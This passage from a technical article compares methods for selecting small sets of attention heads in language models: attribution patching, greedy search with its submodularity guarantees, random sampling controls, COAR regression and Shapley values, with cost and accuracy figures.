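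Estimates with large errors in size can still pick mostly the right heads. On the name task in GPT-2, the top 20 heads by estimated effect included 19 of the 20 with the largest true effects. On the date task, only 70% of the top five heads matched on average. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* found a similar pattern to the name task in the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, where the estimated and true top-20 sets overlapped by 95%, the top-50 sets by 90% and the top-150 sets by 91%. The rank correlation across all heads was only 0.60. The strong heads stood out in both rankings, while the order of the many weak heads was unreliable, which matters little when choosing a small number of heads.

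Attribution patching can agree with real patching in one model but not in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) scored whole layers in two models that control robots from images and instructions. In one, the estimated and true effects had a rank correlation of 0.97. In the other, attribution patching predicted a larger positive effect for changes to the direction in an instruction than for any other type of change, but real patching gave a negative effect for those changes.

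Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to curvature in the rest of the network. Their correction adds the next term of the Taylor series, ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric. This takes one extra backward pass per head, so correcting every head loses much of the speed. They therefore correct only the heads where this term is large relative to the original estimate. On the GPT-2 name task, this kept 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation.

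The correction can also overshoot. On the name task in Pythia-410M, it raised the error from 22% to 47%, and only splitting the change into several smaller steps brought the error below 22%.

Layer normalisation was one suspected source of curvature. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested this on a version of GPT-2 Small trained to work without layer normalisation. Attribution patching was no more accurate on that model, at least for the vectors that pass between layers, which suggests that the main errors come from other parts of the network.

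The MIB benchmark instead tests whether the selected components together reproduce the model's behaviour. Most of its comparisons rank the connections between components rather than whole heads. Its distance score measures how far the result is from the full model's behaviour, with 0 being best. For the name task in GPT-2, connections ranked by real patching scored 0.02, those ranked by attribution patching scored 0.03, and those ranked at random scored 0.75. A non-causal method, which ranks connections by the similarity of the vectors at either end, scored 0.42.

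For Qwen-2.5 0.5B, real patching selected worse than attribution patching, scoring 0.49 against 0.15 (lower is better), even though it measures exact effects. Mueller and colleagues suggest that real patching may have done worse because it runs so slowly that they had to use fewer examples. They also note that both methods score each connection separately, so even exact scores may predict joint effects poorly.

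When the benchmark used attribution patching to rank whole components, the score for GPT-2 was 0.38. This result is weak partly because the benchmark counts selecting a component as selecting all of its outgoing connections, so it is poor evidence of how well attribution patching ranks heads under a budget that counts heads.

### How many prompts does a stable ranking need?

A ranking can be wrong even when every measurement is exact, because the averages depend on which prompts were sampled. Li and colleagues derive how many prompts are enough in their theorem T2. They score each head by its direct attribution, averaged over n independent pairs of prompts. They assume that a head's scores on individual pairs vary around the true average with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation ν.

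For one head, the probability that the average is wrong by more than t is then at most 2·exp(−nt²/2ν²). For N heads, the probability that at least one is wrong by more than t is at most N times as large. Setting that total to δ and solving for t gives the theorem's margin of error:

η = ν · √(2 ln(2N/δ) / n)

With probability at least 1 − δ, all N averages are within η of their true values. In the worst case, a head just inside the top m appears weaker by η and a head just outside appears stronger by η. So if the true absolute scores at ranks m and m + 1 differ by more than 2η, the sample yields exactly the right top m. For a gap of g, the required number of pairs is therefore

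n > 8 · ln(2N/δ) · (ν/g)²

Pythia-410M has 384 heads, so at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) the logarithm is ln(15,360) ≈ 9.64, and n must exceed 77.1 · (ν/g)².

| Gap between the last head in and the first head out | Prompt pairs needed |
|---|---|
| ν | 78 |
| ν/2 | 309 |
| ν/4 | 1,234 |
| ν/10 | 7,712 |

Halving the score gap at the cut quadruples the number of prompts needed, while increasing the number of heads to the 1,200 in GPT2-xl raises it by only 12%. A researcher can therefore use far fewer prompts by placing the cut at a large drop in the scores instead of at a round number of heads.

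Li and colleagues selected heads with batches of 48 prompts for each symbol count. A batch treated as 48 independent pairs guarantees the right shortlist only if the gap exceeds 1.27ν. They kept the top 192 of the 384 heads at this stage, so the relevant gap is in the middle of the list, where one that large is unlikely. In three of their four symbol orderings, each count allows only one prompt, so the batch repeats that prompt and provides no information about others.

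If the condition fails, a wrong head can displace a right one, but their true absolute scores differ by at most 2η, so the two are similar in strength. Such mistakes also matter less when the shortlist is much longer than the final set, as it is here, because the heads near the cutoff are weak. Li and colleagues test the shortlisted heads by intervention and keep 48, then search for a set of at most 12.

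The theorem covers direct attributions, but its argument applies to any score averaged over independent prompts, including effects measured by patching, provided the tails are light enough. The gender-bias ratio may not meet that condition, because a single sentence can multiply it many times. Even if it did, the 44 sentences of WinoGender would guarantee the right top ten for GPT2-small only if the scores of the 10th and 11th heads differed by more than 1.25ν. With the 160 examples of WinoBias, the required gap is 0.66ν. The bound describes the worst case, and real rankings may stabilise with fewer examples, but small differences between neighbouring heads on WinoGender are weak evidence of their true order.

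Averaging over more prompts reduces sampling noise but doesn't remove the errors of attribution patching, because a head's error tends to recur from prompt to prompt. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error in GPT-2, and that their errors on one set of prompts predicted those on another. To correct the averages for attention heads in two Qwen models, they patched some heads on a small set of prompts, recorded how far each estimate was off, and added the average error to the estimates for new prompts.

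On factual questions, the correction reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79%. On the name task, it raised the error by 52% in one of the models, probably because the researchers had measured heads mainly on atypical prompts where the estimates were large. They also did not show that the corrected averages identified more of the ten strongest heads. For choosing a small set, it is still safer to use extra runs to patch the leading candidates directly.

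## How does greedy search work, and why does its cost grow so fast?

Greedy search builds a set one head at a time, testing each candidate together with the heads already in the set. A head that duplicates an earlier choice then scores low, and a head that complements one scores high. For a budget of k, the procedure is:

1. Start with an empty set S.
2. For each head i outside S, intervene on S and i together across the whole dataset and record F(S ∪ {i}).
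3. Add the head with the highest result to S.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until S contains k heads.

The difference F(S ∪ {i}) − F(S) is the *marginal gain* of head i. In the first pass S is empty, so the researcher measures every head alone, which also gives the top-k ranking. Greedy search differs from ranking only in the later passes, which score the remaining heads again.

Greedy search never removes a head once it has been added, so a head that later becomes redundant stays in the set. However, a search for 20 heads also produces the greedy sets of every smaller size. These are useful when every remaining head would lower the effect, because the version that Yan and colleagues describe keeps adding heads until the set is full. Since the budget is only an upper limit, the researcher can choose the best of these sets without any further runs.

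### Counting the runs

The first pass tests N heads, the second N − 1, and the last N − k + 1. The total is

N + (N − 1) + … + (N − k + 1) = Nk − k(k − 1)/2

For ten heads in GPT2-small, this is 1,440 − 45 = 1,395 interventional runs, compared with 144 for ranking. Yan and colleagues give the formula Nk − k(k + 1)/2, which is k runs too low (1,385 here) because their sum starts at N − 1 instead of N. This doesn't affect how the number of runs grows. Li and colleagues use the correct count for a greedy search over positions in a prompt, where choosing 50 of 200 symbols takes 8,775 evaluations.

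The next table gives the counts when the budget is 40% of the heads, the largest fraction that Yan and colleagues tested.

| Model | Heads (N) | Budget (k) | Runs for greedy search | Multiple of ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 144 | 58 | 6,699 | 47 |
| GPT2-medium | 384 | 154 | 47,355 | 123 |
| GPT2-large | 720 | 288 | 166,032 | 231 |
| GPT2-xl | 1,200 | 480 | 461,040 | 384 |

If k stays fixed, doubling the number of heads N roughly doubles the number of runs. If k is a fixed fraction α of the heads, doubling N doubles both the number of passes and the runs in each pass, so the total quadruples. Substituting k = αN into the formula gives about (α − α²/2) · N² runs, or 0.32 · N² when α = 0.4.

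Each run also takes longer on a larger model. Dividing the ranking times that Yan and colleagues report by the number of heads gives about 0.2 seconds per run for GPT2-small on WinoGender and 1.5 seconds for GPT2-xl. GPT2-xl has about eight times as many heads as GPT2-small, but the 40% search needs 69 times as many runs. Each run takes about seven times as long, so the whole search would take nearly 500 times as long.

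The size of the dataset matters just as much. In *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) looked for ten heads in GPT2-small. They considered greedy search computationally intensive and used ranking instead. Greedy search over all 5,083 sentences in their dataset would take about 7.1 million forward passes. The same search over the 44 sentences of WinoGender would take about 61,000.

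Greedy search is impractical for neurons. GPT2-small has 9,216 of them by Yan and colleagues' count, and choosing 5% greedily would take 4.1 million runs. Vig and colleagues therefore ranked neurons instead, though they used greedy search for heads.

### Why no fast method is sure to find the best set

Vig and colleagues note that choosing the best k elements out of N is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the problem's size, and most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists.

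Choosing the best k heads is hard even under simple assumptions about their effects. Suppose each head changes the model's answer on certain sentences, and the effect of a set of heads is the number of sentences on which at least one of them changes the answer. Finding the k heads with the largest effect is then the maximum coverage problem, which is NP-hard.

However, NP-hardness concerns the worst case. It means that no known fast method finds the best set for every possible pattern of effects. If the heads' effects simply add together, sorting the heads by effect finds the best set, and Vig and colleagues don't show that the effects of real heads are among the hard cases. The practical question is how close a fast method can get to the best set.

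### The 63% guarantee

Effects in the coverage model have two useful properties. They are *monotone*, meaning that adding a head never lowers the effect. They are also *submodular*, meaning that a head adds less the larger the set already is. Formally, for any set A inside a larger set B and any head i outside both,

F(A ∪ {i}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {i}) − F(B)

Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that greedy search on a monotone submodular function reaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible effect. Vig and colleagues add that no algorithm can guarantee more with a feasible number of evaluations.

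The proof compares the greedy set G at some step with the best set O of at most k heads:

1. Adding all of O to G would give an effect of at least F(O), because the function is monotone. The gain from doing so is therefore at least the gap F(O) − F(G).
2. By submodularity, the heads of O gain at least as much in total when the researcher tests each one separately with G. Their separate gains therefore sum to at least the gap.
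3. O has at most k heads, so at least one of them gains 1/k of the gap or more. Greedy search picks the head with the largest gain, so it closes at least 1/k of the gap too.

The gap starts at F(O), because intervening on no heads has no effect. After k steps it is at most

(1 − 1/k)ᵏ · F(O) ≤ F(O)/e

For ten heads the factor is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so the guarantee is slightly better than the general one, at 65%.

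Greedy search can miss the best set even when both properties hold. Suppose there are twelve sentences and a budget of two heads. Head P changes the answer on sentences 1 to 6, head Q on 7 to 12, and head R on 3 to 10. Greedy search picks R first because it covers eight sentences, then gains only two more from either P or Q, for a total of ten. P and Q together cover all twelve.

### Why the guarantee does not apply to heads

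Vig and colleagues state that their objective has neither property. Some heads increase the effect more when added to a larger set than to a smaller one, and many heads lower it.

The guarantee can fail when the function is submodular but not monotone. For example, suppose one head has an effect of 1.1 and ten others have an effect of 1 each. The effects of those ten add up, but any set that includes the first head has an effect of exactly 1.1. Greedy search picks the first head and stays at 1.1, while the other ten together would reach 10.

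*Randomised greedy search* avoids some of these traps. At each step, the researcher finds the k heads with the largest marginal gains, replaces any that have negative gains with blanks, and picks one of the k at random. Picking a blank leaves the set unchanged. In the example with a budget of ten, the search avoids the bad head 81% of the time and reaches an average effect of about 5.5. For any submodular function, monotone or not, it achieves on average at least 1/e (about 37%) of the best effect.

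Vig and colleagues acknowledge that the randomised version has the stronger theoretical guarantee for their problem, but they kept plain greedy search because it is easier to interpret. Plain greedy search is deterministic, while a randomised search can return different heads on each run, which is awkward when the list of heads is the finding. They also lost little by this choice, because the 37% guarantee still requires submodularity, and they describe their objective as having "submodular-like properties" without measuring how close to submodular it is.

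### Weak submodularity and the T3 bound

Das and Kempe introduced a way to measure that closeness, the *submodularity ratio* γ. It compares what a group of heads B adds to a set A when the researcher tests the heads of B one at a time with what B adds all at once. A function has ratio γ if, for all the relevant sets,

Σ [F(A ∪ {i}) − F(A)] over the heads i in B ≥ γ · [F(A ∪ B) − F(A)]

For a monotone submodular function, γ is 1. Synergy lowers γ, because a group's members add more together than separately. The proof above still works with γ/k in place of 1/k, and the guarantee becomes 1 − e^(−γ). This guarantee is 63% for γ = 1, 39% for γ = 0.5 and less than 10% for γ = 0.1.

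Greedy search may do far better than these worst-case figures. In the invented five-head example, the pair D and E keeps γ at or below 1/9, so the guarantee is only about 11% of the best effect, but greedy search reaches 7 out of 9.

Li and colleagues apply this theory to attention heads in their theorem T3. Their selection method, balanced utility causal selection (BUC), scores a set of heads by averaging two measures, removal and recovery. *Removal* is the share of the count effect that disappears when the experimenter zeroes the heads. *Recovery* is how closely the experimenter can reproduce the count effect by replacing the heads' outputs with averages from prompts with the opposite count. The maximum score is 1, and changing the output too far lowers the score.

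T3 concerns a simpler quantity, J, which is a weighted average of the raw changes in the two tests, with no penalty for overshooting. Let G be the greedy set of k heads and O the set of at most k heads with the highest J, both from the same pool of candidates. If J is monotone and has submodularity ratio γ on that pool, then

J(G) ≥ (1 − e^(−γ)) · J(O)

The ratio has to hold for unions of up to 2k − 1 heads, which can exceed the budget of k. For a budget of 12, that means unions of up to 23 heads.

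A second part of the theorem carries the bound over to A(H), the summed attribution of a set H. Write α for 1 − e^(−γ), and suppose that J and A differ by at most ε for every set within the budget. Then

A(G) ≥ α · A(O) − (1 + α) · ε

Even with γ = 1, the error ε lowers the guaranteed value by about 1.6ε. If ε is as large as the effects, the bound is useless.

Li and colleagues state that T3 does not cover the search they ran, which maximises the penalised score on a finite set of prompts. The penalised score also fails the theorem's conditions. In their pools of eight heads, adding a head sometimes lowered the score, and the smallest submodularity ratios were between −5.8 and −2.6, while the theorem requires a ratio above zero. A negative ratio means that a group of heads raised the score together although their separate effects summed to a loss, or lowered it together although those effects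 summed to a gain. Li and colleagues note that the drops in score do not settle whether J itself is monotone, because a head that pushes the output too far can raise J and lower the score.

Their step-by-step results contain another sign of synergy. On a submodular function, greedy gains cannot grow from one step to the next. In the ordering with all the Cs first, the first four heads raised the score by about 0.154, 0.145, 0.089 and 0.103. The fourth head could have added at most 0.089 at the third step, or the search would have chosen it then, so it became more useful after the third head was added. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain this, since this ordering allows only one prompt for each count. Anyone who runs a greedy search can make the same check without extra computation.

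Greedy search still did well in the small pools. Eight heads form only 255 non-empty sets, so Li and colleagues tested them all to find the best set of each size. The greedy set never scored more than 0.043 below the best set of the same size, and in one ordering the largest shortfall was 0.021. This is the most direct evidence that greedy search can come close to the best set of heads, even though nothing guarantees that it will. But a pool of eight leaves little room for error, especially at the larger budgets, and Li and colleagues caution that the result doesn't extend to the full pool.

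### Cheaper versions of the search

*Lazy greedy* relies on diminishing returns. If a head's gain can only fall as the set grows, its last measured gain is an upper limit on its current gain. The researcher sorts the heads by their last measured gains and re-tests only the first. If its new gain is still higher than the second head's old gain, no other head can beat it, so the researcher adds it without testing the rest. In the best case, each step after the first takes one run.

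On a submodular function, lazy greedy finds the same set as plain greedy search. When heads have synergy, it can miss a head that has become more useful since its last test, because that head keeps its old, low position in the list. The fourth head in the example from Li and colleagues is such a head, so lazy greedy might have missed it.

*Stochastic greedy* tests only a random sample of the remaining heads at each step and adds the best one. With a sample of (N/k) · ln(1/ε) heads per step, it needs about N · ln(1/ε) runs in total, regardless of k. For monotone submodular functions, its average result is at least 1 − 1/e − ε of the best possible effect, or 53% for ε = 0.1.

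Small samples are risky when many heads do harm. To choose 154 of GPT2-medium's 384 heads, the search samples only six heads per step. Suppose half of the 384 heads help regardless of which others are in the set, and the search has chosen only helpful heads so far. At the last step, 39 of the remaining 231 heads are helpful, and about one sample in three contains none of them. When that happens, the researcher should skip the step instead of adding the least harmful head.

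*Backward elimination* starts with an intervention on all N heads and repeatedly drops the head whose removal reduces the effect least, until k heads remain. This takes N(N + 1)/2 − k(k + 1)/2 runs, which is fewer than forward greedy search takes only if k is more than N/2.

| Method | 10 heads in GPT2-small | 154 heads in GPT2-medium |
|---|---|---|
| Plain greedy | 1,395 | 47,355 |
| Lazy greedy, best case | 153 | 537 |
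| Stochastic greedy, ε = 0.1 | 340 | 924 |
| Backward elimination | 10,385 | 61,985 |

Backward elimination takes more runs, but it can find a better set when heads depend on each other. It starts with every head in the set, so if two heads have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, dropping either one causes a visible loss. In the five-head example, it finds the best pair, D and E, provided that only pairs of heads interact. However, the first removals are based on each head's contribution to a very large set, which may be quite different from its contribution to a set of ten.

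Automated circuit discovery (ACDC), one of the methods that Chintam and colleagues compared, applies a related procedure to the connections between components. It tests connections one at a time and removes those that don't affect the model's performance on the task. A similar rule for heads would avoid testing every remaining head before each removal. However, the number of heads left would depend on how much change in performance the researcher tolerates, so reaching a given number of heads would take some trial and error.

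*Adaptive sampling* reduces waiting time more than computation. With many GPUs, a researcher can test all the candidates for one greedy step in parallel, but each step must wait for the previous one, so selecting 154 heads takes 154 rounds. Adaptive sampling adds heads in batches. Each round estimates how much a head contributes on average when it joins random batches of other candidates, discards the heads that contribute little, and adds a whole batch. The number of rounds can then grow with the logarithm of N instead of with k. Vig and colleagues suggest such methods as a future alternative to ranking for neurons, and cite parallel versions for functions that are not monotone or not submodular.

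### Shortlisting before the search

A simpler way to save runs is to discard most heads before the greedy search begins. BUC, the method of Li and colleagues, first uses attribution, which requires no interventions, to cut the 384 heads of Pythia-410M to 192. It then scores each remaining head individually for removal and recovery, and runs a greedy search over the best 48 to select up to 12.

The greedy stage takes 48 + 47 + … + 37 = 510 set evaluations, and the single-head tests add another 192, for a total of 702. A greedy search for 12 heads among all 384 would take 4,542, about six and a half times as many.

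These evaluations also take more compute than the interventional runs counted earlier, because each prompt needs two altered passes instead of one. For each set, the experimenter zeroes the heads on every prompt, then copies averages into the low-count and high-count prompts. The ratio between the two searches stays the same, since both would use the same score.

The shortlist can miss some of the same heads that ranking misses. Attribution drops heads that act mainly through later layers, and the single-head tests drop heads that do little alone, including heads like D and E that only work together. Greedy search cannot recover a dropped head, and T3 compares the greedy set only with other sets from the same pool.

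A researcher can partly check for such losses by running one evaluation for each of the 336 excluded heads, with that head added to the finished set. If one of them improves the result much more than the last head the search chose, the shortlist was too short. This check would still miss two excluded heads that help only when added together.

It is also unclear how much the greedy stage itself contributes. Li and colleagues compared BUC with ranking by attribution and ranking by single-head patching, but neither ranking used BUC's own score. Any advantage could therefore come from the score instead of the search, and they acknowledge that the benefit of greedy search with the same score and the same pool is untested. Testing this would take little extra computation because the single-head tests already rank the heads by BUC's score, so the researcher would only have to evaluate the top heads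 from that list as a set.

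## What can random sampling of head sets do?

In random sampling, researchers draw sets of heads at random and intervene on each one, whereas greedy search uses every result to decide which set to test next. Researchers can use random sampling to search for a strong set, to check whether another method's set beats chance, or to estimate how much each head contributes. Papers tend to call both the search and the chance check a "random baseline", although researchers report the best of many random sets for the search and their average for the check.

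### Keeping the best of M sets

*Best-of-M sampling* needs no scores for single heads:

1. Draw M sets of exactly k heads, with every such set equally likely.
2. Intervene on each set across the whole dataset and record its effect.
3. Keep the set with the largest effect.

Yan and colleagues use M = 1,000, so each search takes 1,000 interventional runs however many heads the model has. They point out that this is fewer runs than top-k ranking needs once N passes 1,000. Of the models on which they sampled heads, only GPT2-xl has more than 1,000 heads, though even their smallest model has 4,608 neurons.

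The comparison changes when a researcher wants several budgets, because one ranking serves them all but sampling needs fresh draws for each. For the four budgets that Yan and colleagues report, sampling takes 4,000 runs and ranking takes N + 4, where N is the number of heads in the model. Ranking therefore needs fewer runs for any model with fewer than about 4,000 heads.

Drawing sets of exactly k heads also forces harmful heads into large sets. For Qwen3-1.7B on WinoGender, the best sampled effect is 0.041 at 30% of the heads and 0.038 at 40%. The budget is an upper limit, so a researcher who has sampled at both sizes should keep the smaller set.

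### How good is the best of 1,000?

Suppose a behaviour depends on r particular heads. A random set with a fraction α of all the heads contains all r of them with probability of about αʳ, and at least one of M sets does so with probability

1 − (1 − αʳ)ᴹ

| Heads needed (r) | One set, 10% of heads | 1,000 sets, 10% of heads | 1,000 sets, 40% of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
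| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 1 in 100 million | 0.001% | 48% |
| 12 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a billion | 1.7% |

These figures are slightly too high for small models, because each head that takes a place in a set leaves fewer places for the others. In GPT2-small, where 10% is 14 heads, the 63% figure drops to 53%.

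A set can still do well with only some of the important heads. If twelve heads matter, a random set of 10% of all heads contains 1.2 of them on average. Among 1,000 such sets, the one with the most usually contains five or six. If the twelve contribute equally and independently, that set produces about half of their joint effect.

Random sampling has one guarantee, which holds for any number of heads, however they interact. With 95% probability, the best of 1,000 randomly sampled sets is among the top 0.3% of all sets of that size, and it is typically near the top 0.1%. But for ten heads in GPT2-small, the top 0.1% contains about 770 billion sets, and the best of them may be far better than a typical one.

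The gap widens in larger models even when effects add up exactly. Suppose single-head effects in GPT2-xl are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and the budget is 120 heads.

- **Ranking.** The top 10% of a normal distribution averages about 1.75σ, so the 120 highest heads have a joint effect of about 211σ.
- **Sampling.** The effects of random sets have a standard deviation of about 10.4σ. The largest of 1,000 normal draws lies about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, which gives 34σ, or 16% of what ranking finds.

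For 14 heads in GPT2-small, the same calculation gives 47%. A random set's effect varies in proportion to √k, while the ranked set's effect grows in proportion to k. Drawing a million sets instead of 1,000 would help very little, raising the expected maximum from 3.24 to 4.86 standard deviations. Yan and colleagues measured effects that follow the same trend. At 10% on WinoGender, the best sampled set reaches 73% of the ranked set's effect in GPT2-small and 30% in GPT2-xl.

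However, sampling can test two heads together even if neither looks useful by itself. If each of 1,000 random sets contains 10% of the heads, about ten sets will include both members of a given pair. A ranking or a greedy search may never test a pair like D and E in the five-head example together. The pair's effect must still be large enough to stand out from the variation among the other heads in those ten sets.

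### Random sets as a control

A selected set of heads may have a large effect merely because intervening on that many heads disrupts the model. To rule this out, a researcher needs to compare its effect with the average and spread of the effects of random sets of the same size. The random results in Yan and colleagues can't be used for this because each is the maximum over 1,000 sets. Yan and colleagues included random sampling mainly to compare running times.

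Li and colleagues use random sets as a control for BUC, their greedy method. Each control set contains the same number of heads from each layer as BUC's set, but the heads are chosen at random. They drew 120 such sets in each of five repetitions. The table gives removal and recovery, the two halves of BUC's score. Recovery here covers only copying averages from high-count prompts into low-count ones.

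| Order of the symbols | Heads selected | Removal: selected / random | Recovery: selected / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 1 | 0.906 / 0.020 | 0.998 / 0.048 |
| All Cs first | 12 | 0.655 / 0.043 | 0.765 / 0.075 |
| Alternating | 3 | 0.916 / 0.061 | 0.937 / 0.051 |
| Random | about 7 | 0.866 / 0.069 | 0.813 / 0.061 |

Matching the layers matters because a head's depth can change its influence. A late head has few layers after it that could compensate for its loss. An early head may have had its effect at earlier positions in the prompt and do little at the last position, where Li and colleagues intervene. If the selected heads came from influential layers and the controls from any layer, the selected heads could have a larger effect just because of their depth.

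Layer matching leaves few possible controls when the selected set is small. The single head selected for the all-Bs-first order is in layer 10, which has 16 heads. Drawing 120 controls therefore tests the same heads repeatedly and can show at most that the selected head is the strongest of the 16.

Controls may also need to match the length of the selected heads' output vectors. Removing a long output vector tends to disturb the model more than removing a short one, whatever information it carries. Li and colleagues tested sets of the heads with the longest output vectors in the selected layers. The sum of removal and recovery (maximum 2) was 0.45 to 0.61 for these sets, 0.07 to 0.13 for random sets from the same layers, and 1.41 to 1.88 for BUC. The random figures use recovery in one direction only, but the difference is too large for that to explain. Vector length therefore accounts for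 some, but far from all, of BUC's lead over random heads.

In a separate set of experiments at higher numerical precision, Li and colleagues drew 30 control sets from each of three families for every comparison:

- **Layer-matched** sets have the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set.
- **Shortlist** sets come from the 48 heads that passed the single-head tests. They show whether the final search improves on a random choice among promising heads.
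- **Norm-matched** sets replace each selected head with one of the four heads in its layer whose output vectors are closest to it in length.

The removal scores in the table come only from layer-matched controls, so they do not separate the effect of vector length from the effect of the selection. Norm matching does separate them, but it allows a selected head to be its own replacement. Since no other head is closer in length, about a quarter of the selected heads reappear in the control, which makes the control stronger and the measured advantage smaller.

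The number of draws limits how strong a statistical claim can be. If b of R random sets score at least as high as the selected set, the usual estimate of the p-value is (1 + b)/(1 + R). With 30 draws, this estimate can't be lower than 1/31, or about 3.2%.

### Giving chance the same search

Random controls have another disadvantage because only the selected set was chosen by a search. Even among equally good heads, a search will find some that happen to score well on the prompts it uses.

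Li and colleagues addressed this by rerunning the whole selection, from the shortlist to the greedy search, on data with scrambled labels. In each of 99 trials, they took matched pairs of high-count and low-count prompts and swapped the two labels in each pair with probability one half. They could do this only for the random symbol order, because each of the other orders has just one distinct pair. With the true labels, the selected heads brought the model's response 2.69 units closer to the target. No trial with scrambled labels matched this, so the p-value is 0.01, the lowest possible with 99 trials.

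This test is easy to pass, however. The improvement can never exceed the size of the count effect in the data, and random swapping across 96 pairs shrinks that effect to roughly a tenth, so almost any set that acts on the real effect would beat the scrambled trials. The result confirms that BUC's heads influence a real difference between the prompts, but it provides little evidence about whether other heads would do as well.

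A stricter control would use best-of-M sampling, which gives random sampling as many chances to fit the selection data as BUC has. BUC evaluates 702 sets, so the researcher would draw 702 random sets of the final size, keep the one that performs best on the selection prompts, and compare it with BUC's set on new prompts.

### Estimating scores from random sets

Best-of-M sampling uses one of its 1,000 results and discards the rest. Regression uses all of them to give each head a score. It fits the formula

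F(m) ≈ b + w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w_N·m_N

where mᵢ is 1 if the set contains head i and 0 otherwise. The researcher chooses the constant b and the scores wᵢ that minimise the sum of squared differences between predicted and measured effects. Shah and colleagues call their version COAR, short for component attribution via regression. They assign 1 to the components left intact, which only reverses the signs of the scores.

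They fit separate scores for every test image. For choosing heads, one regression on the dataset average is enough, because averaging the scores from separate regressions gives the same result when they all use the same sampled head sets.

COAR outperforms the summed effects of single components in two other image classifiers as well as in the vision transformer. The table gives the correlation between predicted and true outputs for new random sets, first with the same fraction of components zeroed as during fitting and then with a larger fraction.

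| Model | Components | Random sets | Fraction zeroed | Correlation, single effects | Correlation, COAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 | 50,000 | 10%, then 15% | 0.52, then 0.38 | 0.75, then 0.68 |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 | 100,000 | 5%, then 10% | 0.34, then 0.10 | 0.65, then 0.48 |

Shah and colleagues found that COAR still beat the alternatives with two to five times fewer sets. They also report that it predicts the effects of ablations in the language models GPT-2 and Phi-2.

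"Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation" turns COAR scores into a set by ranking the components again, this time accounting for side effects. It uses a t-statistic to compare each component's COAR scores on target images with those on reference images, then zeroes the k components at one end of the ranking. Zeroing eight of ResNet-50's 22,720 filters this way cut its accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences from 66% to 20% while preserving its overall accuracy.

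### How many random sets does the regression need?

An ordinary regression needs at least as many different sets as it has unknowns. For GPT2-small it has 145 unknowns (144 head scores and the constant), so the 1,000 runs of a best-of-M search would be enough for a fit. For GPT2-xl it has 1,201, so 1,000 runs would not determine them all.

The precision depends on how often each head appears. If r is the typical error that remains after fitting, the standard error of a score is roughly

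r / √(M · α · (1 − α))

With 1,000 sets, this is r/9.5 if each set contains 10% of the heads and r/15.8 if each contains half. Interactions between heads raise r because the formula has no term for them, so the researcher needs more runs even if they only want a ranking.

Sparse regression can estimate the heads' scores from fewer runs than there are heads. The *lasso* adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute scores, which sets many of them to exactly zero. In compressed sensing theory, if only s of N heads matter, the number of runs needed is proportional to s · ln(N/s). For 20 of 1,200 heads, that is about 82 times a constant, so a few hundred runs might be enough. But this result holds only if the other 1,180 heads have almost no effect, which may not be true of real models, given the half-half rule that Yan and colleagues describe.

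COAR draws sets that are all the same size, so its regression can't separate the constant b from a shift shared by all the scores. If each set contains k heads, adding c to every score and subtracting k · c from b leaves every prediction unchanged. The order of the heads is unaffected, but the signs of their scores are arbitrary, so the researcher can't tell which heads do harm and should be left out. Drawing sets of different sizes solves this problem.

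### What a fitted score measures

Suppose each head enters a random set independently with probability α. With enough sets, the score of head i becomes the average change in effect from adding it to such a set. If only pairs of heads interact, that average is

wᵢ = aᵢ + α · Σⱼ d(i,j)

where aᵢ is the single-head effect and d(i,j) is the deviation of a pair from additivity. A larger α gives more weight to interactions. In the five-head example, A and B have a deviation of −4, and D and E have one of +8:

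| Head | Alone (α = 0) | α = 0.1 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 3 |
| B | 4.5 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 0.5 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| E | 0.5 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 4.5 |

At α = 0.1, heads A and B still score highest, with a joint effect of 5.5. At α = 0.4, which matches a budget of two heads out of five, D and E score highest, with a joint effect of 9. It therefore makes sense to sample sets of about the size the researcher wants to select.

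The linear formula can still fail because it gives D a high score whether or not E is available. With a budget of one head, the scores at α = 0.4 would select D or E, with an effect of 0.5, instead of A, with an effect of 5. Adding a term for each pair of heads would fix this, but GPT2-small has 10,296 pairs, each needing its own coefficient.

Testing the formula on new random sets detects only part of the problem. A selected set contains all the highest-scoring heads, whereas a random 10% set contains about a tenth of them. The selected set is therefore unlike any in the sample, and its heads may interact differently, so the researcher should measure its effect directly.

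### Shapley values

The *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory, doesn't require choosing a single α. A head's Shapley value is its marginal gain when heads are added one at a time, averaged over all possible orders. The values sum exactly to the effect of intervening on every head. Each value also equals the head's regression score averaged over every α from 0 to 1. When only pairs interact, this gives the α = 0.5 column above, where each head receives half of every deviation it takes part in.

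There are far too many orders to try them all, so researchers sample:

1. Draw a random order of the heads.
2. Intervene on the first head, then on the first two, and so on, with one run for each set.
3. Credit each head with the change in effect when it joins.
4. Repeat with new orders and average each head's gains.

Each random order of the N heads takes N runs and gives one gain per head. The error in a head's average gain shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so 1,000 orders reduce it to about 3% of the spread in that head's gains. For GPT2-small, that takes 144,000 runs, about a hundred times as many as a greedy search for ten heads.

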